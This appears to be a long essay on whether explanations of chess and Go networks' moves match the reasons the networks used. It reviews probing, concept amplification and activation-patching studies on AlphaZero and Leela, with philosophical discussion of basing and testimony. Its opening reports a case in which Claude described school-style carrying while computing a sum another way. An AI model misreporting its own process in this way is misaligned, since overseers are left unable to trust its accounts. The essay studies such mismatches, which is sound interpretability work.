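In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the language model Claude, published a clear example of an explanation that was correct and learnable but wrong about the model. They traced the steps inside one version of Claude as it added 36 and 59, and found two parallel processes. One produced a rough estimate of the total. The other worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always gives a number ending in 5. Together these are enough to get the answer, because if the estimate narrows the total to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

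When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5. A child who learned this from Claude could add numbers she had never seen before, so the explanation would pass a test of teachability. It is also sound, because carrying always works, but Claude did not get 95 that way. Claude had presumably learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, and had learned to add separately, through training that made its answers more accurate, so its explanation need not match its method.

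We can't tell from one example how common such mismatches are. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) tests how faithful language models' explanations of their own answers are by replacing some of the activations inside the models, and compares the results with ratings of how plausible the explanations are. The more plausible explanations tended to be more faithful. This is mildly encouraging, but the ratings came from another language model, GPT-4o, and the researchers urge caution because their sample was small.

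There is also no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions. The conclusions drawn from these measures can vary by task and model.

AlphaZero can't misdescribe its own moves, because it doesn't describe them. All the descriptions in the grandmaster study came from people.

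### Who supplied the reasons?

In the teaching phase, the grandmasters had an hour to study AlphaZero's lines for at least twelve puzzles, or at most five minutes per puzzle. The lines came without labels, so each player had to supply a reason for the moves, and two players who saw the same lines might have supplied different reasons.

Schut and colleagues gave no credit to a player who found AlphaZero's move but wrote down incorrect reasoning, so the test was a little stricter than a count of matching moves. But they could check that reasoning only against the position and AlphaZero's lines. A comment could fit both perfectly without corresponding to anything in the network, and a player who wrote very little gave them less to object to.

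Schut and colleagues also wrote the verbal descriptions of the concepts. In their published article, they describe the concept behind the queen's retreat to c1 as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and acknowledge that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them. To help interpret the concepts, they linked those that tended to occur in the same positions. Of the 625,681 possible links among 791 concepts, 180,609 were present, an average of 228 leading out of each concept. With so many links, one could write several quite different descriptions of the same vector, each with some statistical support.

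An observer can easily supply a reason that the machine may not have had. In a drawn position from the study, AlphaZero, playing Black, pushes a pawn to g4, which forces the draw. According to the grandmaster who studied the position, the engine had already calculated that the game was a draw, so it made no difference which drawing move it played. For a human, though, the pawn push was the worst of these moves, because Black could have kept playing for a win without any danger. A spectator might nevertheless conclude that AlphaZero chose the move to avoid risk.

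Schut and colleagues agree that AlphaZero doesn't distinguish between moves that equalise. If so, "it forces the draw" is a true description that a pupil could learn, but it doesn't explain why AlphaZero preferred that move to the other drawing moves. But the claim that AlphaZero doesn't distinguish between them is also an interpretation of its behaviour, and nobody seems to have checked it inside the network.

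### Reading human concepts from AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked inside the network for concepts that people already had. They treated a concept as a function that assigns a number to each position, such as 1 if the side to move has both its bishops and 0 otherwise. They took many concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, including mobility and king safety, and wrote 116 more themselves.

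For each concept and each layer, they fitted a probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept from the activations z:

g(z) = w · z + b

The weights w and the constant b belong to the probe, and the network itself stays unchanged. (For yes-or-no concepts, another function turns the result into a probability.) They used up to 100,000 positions from human games to fit each probe and 30,000 others to test it. For numerical concepts, the score is

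r² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors) / (the squared errors from always guessing the average)

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

The preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that many concepts became much easier to read from the network's activations after about 32,000 training steps, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. After 64,000 steps, activations from the tenth layer onwards predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75.

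These probes have much better support than a vector fitted to a few dozen comparisons. With 16,384 weights, a probe can't fit arbitrary labels on 100,000 positions, and when McGrath and colleagues tried random labels, the probes scored zero. They also tried probes on the raw input and on an untrained network to see how much AlphaZero's training had added. The network's activations clearly contain information about many human concepts.

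### Why readable information may go unused

But this doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the information. The input already contains everything about the position. Later layers can make that information easier to read or lose some of it, but they can't add to it. So a concept may be readable in a layer only because earlier layers haven't erased it. For example, the number of pieces each side has can be read from every layer even before training, when the network plays at random.

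One of the Stockfish concepts, "imbalance", adjusts the value of the pieces according to how they combine. A probe can read it in AlphaZero's early layers but not at the end of the network's main body. To see which concepts mattered for the evaluation, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's value from six Stockfish concepts:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

Here c lists the six concepts, and tanh is a function that keeps the result between −1 and +1. Mobility, king safety and threats gained substantial weights during training, but the weight on imbalance ended near zero. McGrath and colleagues take this as consistent with imbalance playing no direct role in the evaluation. Someone who had seen only the probes from the early layers might have listed imbalance among AlphaZero's reasons.

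The weights are not conclusive, though. The network may still use a concept with a small weight in an intermediate calculation, and a concept with a large weight may only be correlated with what the network uses, as a side with more pieces also tends to have more moves available. McGrath and colleagues say that methods of this type show correlation, not causation.

A probe can have the same problem. If the network represents how many squares a rook can reach, a probe for open files may do well, because rooks on open files usually reach many squares. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't reveal this, since the number of reachable squares predicts open files there too.

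To distinguish the two, we have to change something and see what happens. Changing the position is awkward because chess concepts are entangled. The 2021 preprint gives the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. If the queen moves out of danger, the king is in check, and many other things change as well. Changing the activations directly avoids this, but it may put the network into a state that never arises in play, where its output may be meaningless.

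Even a complete list of the concepts a network uses may not explain its choice between two good moves. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and compared the results in the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which many players consider two of Black's third moves equally good. The table shows the policy's probability for each of these moves.

| Training run | Knight to f6 | Pawn to a6 |
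|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% |

A pupil could learn excellent reasons for the knight move from the second network. But those reasons are just as good in the first and fourth runs, where the network strongly prefers the pawn move, so they can't fully explain the second network's choice. That choice must depend partly on chance events in its training.

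### Turning a concept up

Schut and colleagues did change AlphaZero's activations, in an experiment that they call concept amplification. They used the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of puzzles that people had sorted by theme, with 100 positions for each. The themes include open files, knight outposts and "square vacancy". Schut and colleagues found a vector v for each theme and then moved the activations z towards it:

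z̃ = (1 − α) z + α β (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) v

Here α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the original activations to replace, and β controls the strength of the concept. The fraction gives the concept vector the same length as the activations before β scales it.

They counted how often the policy's favourite move was among the puzzle's solutions, both with the change (Ã) and without it (A), and calculated

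(Ã − A) / A

Amplifying a theme's vector could improve the policy's performance on that theme's puzzles. Going from 50 solved puzzles to 55, for example, would be a 10% improvement. The improvement was largest for the vectors that had done best at ranking new pairs of positions. These results are better evidence than a probe could provide, because they show that changing the activations along these vectors can change AlphaZero's preferred move.

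Oddly, though, the experiment changes the activations mostly by shrinking them, because Schut and colleagues set β to 0.01. If α is 0.5, the formula halves the original activations and adds a concept vector only a hundredth as long as what remains. Even if α is 0.9, the added vector is only 9% as long as what remains.

Shrinking everything equally should hardly affect the order of the moves near the end of the policy calculation, but it could matter more in earlier layers. Repeating the experiment with random vectors would show how much of the improvement comes from the concept, but Schut and colleagues mention no such comparison in their account of the experiment. Better vectors did give better results, which partly makes up for this because the shrinking is the same for all of them.

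Raising β lowered the score in the policy layer on the two themes that the researchers used to choose β, from 59.4 at 0.01 to 47.8 at 1 and 40.3 at 2. We would expect this if large values of β pushed the network into unfamiliar states.

Amplifying a concept also doesn't show why AlphaZero originally chose a move, because a concept may change the choice when amplified yet have little effect at its normal strength. The themes in this experiment came from people, and Schut and colleagues seem not to have run the same test on the concepts they discovered, including the 13 they taught to the grandmasters. So we don't know whether AlphaZero's choices depend on those concepts.

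### Following a future move through Leela

More precise interventions are possible. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the open-source program Leela Chess Zero (Lc0). They investigated whether its policy network looks ahead without a tree search or relies entirely on rules of thumb about the current position. McGrath and colleagues had found signs that AlphaZero's network looks one move ahead, but only by reading its activations.

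Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change what the network has computed about a single square.

In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. A chess teacher would explain the sacrifice by pointing to the mate on h4. That explanation is faithful only if Leela's preference for the knight move depends on something it has computed about the rook move.

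Jenner and colleagues tested this with a technique called activation patching:

- They made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions.
- They ran it on the original position again, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed position.
- They measured how much this reduced the network's preference for the correct move.

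They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a smaller, weaker version of the network. Such changes should involve something subtler than an unprotected queen. They also kept only the 22,500 or so puzzles, out of 900,000, that Leela could solve and the weaker network couldn't.

The square where White's next move lands, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. (The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).) The most important of the other squares in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. This comparison leaves out the square that was changed on the board and the square where the first move lands.

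They also found how some of this information reaches the first move. Leela has 360 attention heads, which are components that move information between squares. One head often moves information from the landing square of White's second move to the landing square of the first. Cutting only this connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Cutting this connection had a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together.

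A probe could also predict White's second move from Leela's activations with 92% accuracy. The probe alone would not show that Leela uses this information, but the interventions show that its choice depends on information of this type. At least for many of these puzzles, "the sacrifice works because of the rook move that follows" is both a sound explanation and a partly faithful one.

The explanation is only partly faithful because Leela may not calculate the line as a human would. A human has to consider Black's reply, but the squares in that reply didn't have a similarly large effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of the puzzles. They also don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In 83% of their puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, Black's reply lands on the same square as White's first move, usually because Black captures a sacrificed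 piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17%.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continues this work on the same network. Leela's input normally includes earlier positions from the game, but both studies use a version that Jenner and colleagues adapted to take only the current position. This version plays equally well, and researchers can change a position without inventing a matching history for it.

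*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that a chess network's learned priors, its general tendencies to favor certain moves, override its look-ahead. A network might therefore find a winning line and still rank another move higher. Interventions could then show that the network had computed the line, but the line would not explain the move it ranked higher.

### Removing a concept

The most direct way to test whether AlphaZero uses a discovered concept to choose moves would be to remove the concept vector from the network's activations. If AlphaZero does use the concept, its moves should change in the concept's prototype positions but not in others.

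One could simply set the concept's strength, v · z, to zero. But zero may itself be unusual, so it would be better to replace the strength with its average m over ordinary positions:

z′ = z + ((m − v · z) / ‖v‖²) v

For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8), z = (2, 1) and m = 0.5. The concept's strength is 2, and the formula gives z′ = (1.1, −0.2), whose strength is 0.5. But AlphaZero's layers set negative activations to zero, so the network would never produce −0.2 on its own. Even this careful removal can create an unnatural state, so researchers would have to check that it doesn't harm the network's play in general.

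They would also have to choose where to remove the vector. Schut and colleagues fitted each vector to positions along a line of play, not just to the starting position. A concept may therefore affect AlphaZero's choice because the network gives a high value to positions later in the line, so researchers should remove it from every position the search evaluates. Removing a concept from layer 19 could affect both the policy and the value. Removing one from layer 23 could affect only the policy, and the search might still find the same move because the move has a high value. Researchers should therefore record which move the policy gives the highest probability as well as which move the search selects.

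The comparison positions need to resemble the prototypes in other ways. In particular, the search should have found one line clearly better than the rest, since a small disturbance can easily reverse a close decision. The table gives made-up results.

| Moves that change on prototypes | Moves that change elsewhere | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | AlphaZero's choice depends on the concept |
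| 60% | 60% | The removal damages its play in general |
| 10% | 10% | AlphaZero doesn't need this vector |

Researchers should repeat the test with random vectors, adjusted to disturb the activations equally, and with the vectors of other concepts. Concept vectors can overlap, so a familiar concept might be responsible for the result. For example, if two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, removing one completely also removes 36% of the other's squared length. It would also help to see which moves replace the original ones. If the concept makes AlphaZero prefer its chosen line, removing the concept should often make it choose one of the lines it had rated lower.

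A result like the one in the last row wouldn't prove that the concept plays no part. The network may have another way to compute the same thing. The extraction method also favours sparse vectors, so it may have found only a fragment of a concept that the network spreads over many activations. Removing that fragment would leave most of the concept in place.

If the test succeeded, researchers would still have to connect the vector with what a grandmaster had learned. They could ask the grandmaster what condition the idea depends on, then change that condition, for instance by moving Black's pawn back to h7 in the queen sacrifice. If the grandmaster's reason matches AlphaZero's, the concept's strength and the value of the sacrifice should both fall. Restoring the concept's original strength, with the pawn still on h7, should then bring back some of the value. Jenner and colleagues used a weaker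 network to find changes that mattered in a subtle way, and researchers could use the weaker version of AlphaZero for the same purpose here.

All this would take far less of the grandmasters' time than the teaching experiment did. But outsiders can't do it with AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues say sharing the network's weights isn't technically feasible at present, so other researchers would have to extract new concepts from an open program such as Leela and test those.

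## If the taught reason is sound but the network did not use it, what has been validated?

Suppose researchers removed a concept from AlphaZero's network, ruled out any duplicate of it elsewhere in the network, and AlphaZero's moves stayed the same. A grandmaster who had learned the concept would still play better chess. Her improvement would validate the concept as chess knowledge, but it would not show that AlphaZero used the concept to choose its moves.

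A taught reason can be sound or unsound, and the network may or may not have used it. The table gives an example of each combination. A lesson counts as successful here if the pupil matches the program's moves in new positions more often than before.

| Taught reason | Example | What a successful lesson shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and operative | Leela sacrifices a knight because of the rook mate that follows. | The pupil has learned good chess. Only experiments on the network show that Leela used the same reason. |
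| Sound but not operative | A tablebase lists a rook move, and a teacher explains that it cuts off Black's king. | The pupil has learned good chess from a source that contains no reasons. |
| Unsound but operative | KataGo ignores a threat to a large ring of stones because its network rates the ring as safe. | The pupil can predict KataGo and will lose the same stones. |
| Neither | A noughts-and-crosses program opens in a corner because its list of moves starts there. A commentator explains that a corner opening always wins. | The false reason happens to pick out the program's moves. |

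The pupil's score could be the same in all four cases. In the last case, she has learned nothing true about the game or the program. Noughts and crosses is a draw with correct play, so no opening always wins. But a corner is a good place to start, so a judge who compared her opening move with perfect play would find no fault with it. Her false belief would hurt her only if she acted on it in another way, such as by betting on the game.

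### One move, two reasons

A simple chess ending shows how a sound rationalization for a move can differ from the reason the network used. White has a king on d3 and a pawn on e3. Black has only a king, on e6, and it is White's turn. White wins if the white king reaches d5, e5 or f5, because from there it can escort the pawn to the far end of the board.

The only winning move is king to e4. The kings then face each other with one square between them and Black has to move, so White has what chess players call the opposition. If Black's king steps to d6, White's king goes to f5. If it steps to f6, White's king goes to d5, and if it retreats, White's king advances to e5.

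Suppose a program plays king to e4 because it follows the rule "put the king directly in front of the pawn". A coach explains to a pupil that the move takes the opposition. Her explanation is sound, but it is a rationalization because the program never compares the positions of the two kings.

If Black's king is on d6 instead of e6, White must play king to d4 to take the opposition, and this is again the only winning move. The program still plays king to e4. Black replies with king to e6, White has to give way, and the game is a draw.

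Suppose the coach's pupil and a second pupil, who has learned the program's rule, each solve ten puzzles with the same pieces shifted to other files. The coach's reason and the program's rule lead to the same move in eight puzzles and to different moves in the other two. The coach's pupil finds all ten winning moves but agrees with the program only eight times, while the second pupil agrees with the program all ten times but finds only eight winning moves. If researchers scored them by agreement with the program, as Schut and colleagues scored the grandmasters, the weaker player would score higher.

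AlphaZero would be less likely to make this mistake because it searches through Black's reply and many later positions. A bad operative reason in its network would affect the move only if the search did not correct for it.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Philosophers distinguish between having good reasons for a belief and holding the belief for those reasons. In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri illustrates the difference with two jurors. The defendant is guilty, and both jurors have followed the trial closely and have good evidence of his guilt. Miss Knowit believes he is guilty because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious.

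Both jurors have good reasons to believe the conclusion, so it is *propositionally justified* for both. Only Miss Knowit's belief is *doxastically justified*, because she bases it on those reasons and Miss Not does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines the basing relation as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it.

Two chess players could differ in the same way. Both know about the opposition, and both move the king from d3 to e4. One does it to take the opposition, and the other because she likes to keep her king in front of her pawn. Taking the opposition is a good reason for either player to make the move, but only the first acts on it.

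Unlike the jurors, who have heard the evidence, a beginner who copies the winning move from a tablebase may never have heard of the opposition. The opposition makes her move good, but it does not yet give her a justification for believing that it is good.

If a brain lesion makes someone believe something, the lesion is a reason why she believes it, but not her reason for believing it. *Epistemic Reasons II* compares this with the distinction in ethics between explanatory and motivating reasons for action. A similar distinction applies to moves, since they are actions rather than beliefs. A network's choice of move may have only an explanatory reason. If a rounding error decides between two equal moves, it explains the choice, but nobody would call it a reason for the move.

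According to most theories, someone holds a belief for a particular reason only if that reason causes the belief, but not every cause counts. The encyclopedia entry gives an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. A man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets flustered, spills hot tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his evidence for it. Experiments that disturb a whole network to test one concept face the same problem.

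*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes an alternative on which a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise the belief if they lost the reason. This suggests a test for moves. Moving Black's king to d6 removes the opposition, which was the coach's reason for playing king to e4, but the program still plays the move. By this test, its choice did not rest on the opposition.

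Kevin McCain's theory, which the encyclopedia entry also covers, is stricter. It requires that intervening on a reason can directly change the belief, and that the person's reasons together would sustain the belief if all its other direct causes were switched off. Removing a concept from a network tests only the first condition. To test the second, researchers would have to keep the concept and switch off everything else that feeds directly into the choice. Hardly any single concept could pass, since a network with only the information that White could take the opposition could not select a square to move to. On this theory, a move would usually rest on a large set of features, and a concept that a grandmaster could name might be one of them.

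Other philosophers think it can be enough to recognise that a reason is good. Keith Lehrer imagines a lawyer who believes that his client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. The lawyer then finds a complicated but correct argument for the client's innocence. He sees that the argument is good, but he wants so strongly to believe the client is guilty that it could not have convinced him without the card reading. Lehrer thinks the lawyer now knows that his client is innocent. Alvin Goldman disagrees, because the card reading alone still produces the belief.

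This dispute matters for a grandmaster who plays a move by instinct and works out afterwards why it is good. If Lehrer is right, she may know from her analysis that the move wins, even though the analysis did not influence her choice. The dispute is less relevant to AlphaZero because nobody has shown that it has any view of its own reasons.

Silva's *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?* challenges the idea that a justified belief must be based on the person's good reasons. But even if he is right, we can't predict what a player will do next from a reason that has no effect on her.

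### A teacher who does not believe the lesson

Many philosophers have denied that you can come to know something by taking the word of a speaker who doesn't know it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, one of their main motives is an analogy with memory, since you can't know something today by remembering it if you didn't know it before. If the same were true of learning from machines, a grandmaster who learned a sound reason from AlphaZero would have shown that AlphaZero knew it.

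Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample is a schoolteacher called Stella, a case that *On Testimony and Transmission* (Carter and Nickel) quotes in full. Stella is a devout creationist whose belief rests on faith, though she accepts that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly favours evolution. She thinks a teacher should present what the evidence best supports, so she consults reliable books and prepares careful notes. She tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and her pupils believe her.

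The pupils seem to know what Stella taught them, even though she does not know it herself because she does not believe it. Lackey concludes that a speaker whose statements are reliable can give a hearer knowledge that the speaker lacks.

In the same way, the coach's pupil knows why king to e4 wins, but her knowledge does not prove that the program used this reason, just as the children's knowledge does not prove that Stella believes in evolution.

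Defenders of the older view have several replies. Faulkner (2009), in a review of Lackey's book *Learning from Words*, accepts that the children know but argues that Stella only connects them to the source of their knowledge, such as the biologists behind her books. On this view, a speaker can pass on knowledge without having it, as long as somebody earlier in the chain has it.

Carter and Nickel designed a case to block this reply. Three religious physicists expect that a certain particle does not exist, because its existence would refute one of their beliefs. One of them observes the particle and submits a paper about it. The other two referee the paper, repeat the experiment, and confirm the result. None of the three believes the result, and neither does Stella, who teaches it to her physics class. The students who believe Stella apparently know that the particle exists, even though neither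 she nor the physicists know it.

Robert Audi raises a different objection. If Stella would teach anything her school required, her pupils were merely lucky that the lesson was true, so they don't know it. If they also have reason to think the school teaches only truths, they do know it, but not from her word alone. Carter and Nickel answer that Stella chose the physics result for an optional course and could have taught something else. They add that Audi's second point would disqualify nearly everything children learn in a classroom.

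Tyler Burge once held that the first speaker in the chain must have the knowledge. He now holds that it can be spread across the chain, so that no one person has all of it. Mathematicians and scientists often produce knowledge together in this way. Carter and Nickel doubt that we need to find knowledge in the chain at all. A scientific instrument that gives its readings in words can let its users know things, although nobody would insist that the instrument knows them.

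But defenders of the older view can accept this about instruments. Faulkner discusses another of Lackey's cases, a woman whose brain damage makes her misidentify animals and whose surgically altered way of lying makes her statements about them true. He agrees that people can learn from her, but only as they learn from a thermometer, by relying on its readings usually being right. He does not count this as knowledge on another person's word. Greco (2015), in *What is Transmission?*, similarly allows that speakers may pass on knowledge in a special way, even though not all knowledge from testimony is of this kind.

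The two sides disagree about what is special about taking someone's word, but this matters less for AlphaZero because it told the grandmasters nothing. They learned by studying its moves, as a geologist learns by studying a rock. So even someone who thinks a speaker must know what she teaches has no good reason to conclude that AlphaZero knew what the grandmasters learned.

A machine may also be a less knowledgeable source than Stella. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, point out that speakers like her have everything knowledge requires except belief. She understands the theory and could answer questions about it. The program that puts its king in front of its pawn has nothing corresponding to the opposition. If knowledge can be spread across several sources, as Burge thinks, one might look for it in AlphaZero's network, its search and the researchers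 who grouped the puzzles. But finding it there would not show that the knowledge had produced the moves.

### Improving one's play and trusting the machine

A player who wants to win more pawn endings only needs to learn a sound reason and use it properly, so she loses nothing if the coach was wrong that the program used that reason.

Turri's main argument is that someone can base a belief on good reasons and still reason badly, so the second requirement matters. His Miss Improper relies on the right evidence against the defendant, but only because she reads in her tea leaves that it is strong. A chess pupil could misuse the opposition by applying it to a pawn on the edge of the board, where a defending king in front of the pawn can hold the draw even if White has the opposition.

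Someone deciding whether to rely on the program in new positions needs to know whether it uses the coach's reason. Suppose it has solved 20 puzzles out of 20, all with Black's king on the same file as the pawn. At the usual 95% confidence level, this rules out an error rate above about 14% on puzzles of that type. If the program used the coach's reason, we could also expect it to do well when Black's king stood one file to the side. But it follows its own rule, so it will fail there every time. If a quarter of the positions in real games were of this kind, it would throw away a win in one game out of four.

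A user who knows the operative reason can predict where the program will fail. She can let it play when the black king is on the pawn's file and check its move otherwise. The coach's explanation, though better chess, would lead her to trust the program in positions where it fails. Similarly, no sound explanation of KataGo's good moves would have warned its users about large rings of stones.

Finding that the program used a sound reason once is not enough. Graham and Bachman discuss Christopher Peacocke's example of Mary, who sometimes finds out that it is raining by looking and sometimes works it out from astrology. Peacocke thinks that a friend who takes her word for it doesn't know that it is raining, even when she has looked. A network could likewise respond to the opposition in some positions and follow a crude habit in others. Researchers who intervene on it in one position learn what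 drove its choice there, but they would have to repeat the experiment in many other positions before relying on the result.

It is reasonable to trust a program for its long record of good moves when the new positions resemble the old ones, just as people trust thermometers that have long given correct readings without knowing how they work. A large, varied test would soon expose the program's rule about kings and pawns, but only if it included the positions that matter. Testers may not think of those positions, as happened with KataGo's rings. Someone who knows what drives the program's choice can work out which positions to test.

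A sound reason that the program does not use can still help people supervise it. If the program plays king to e4 when Black's king is on d6, a pupil who understands the opposition can see that the move is wrong and overrule it. But she will overrule it only if she trusts her own reason more than the program's record. If she believes the program taught her the opposition, she may decide the move is an exception she does not yet understand, and copy the mistake.
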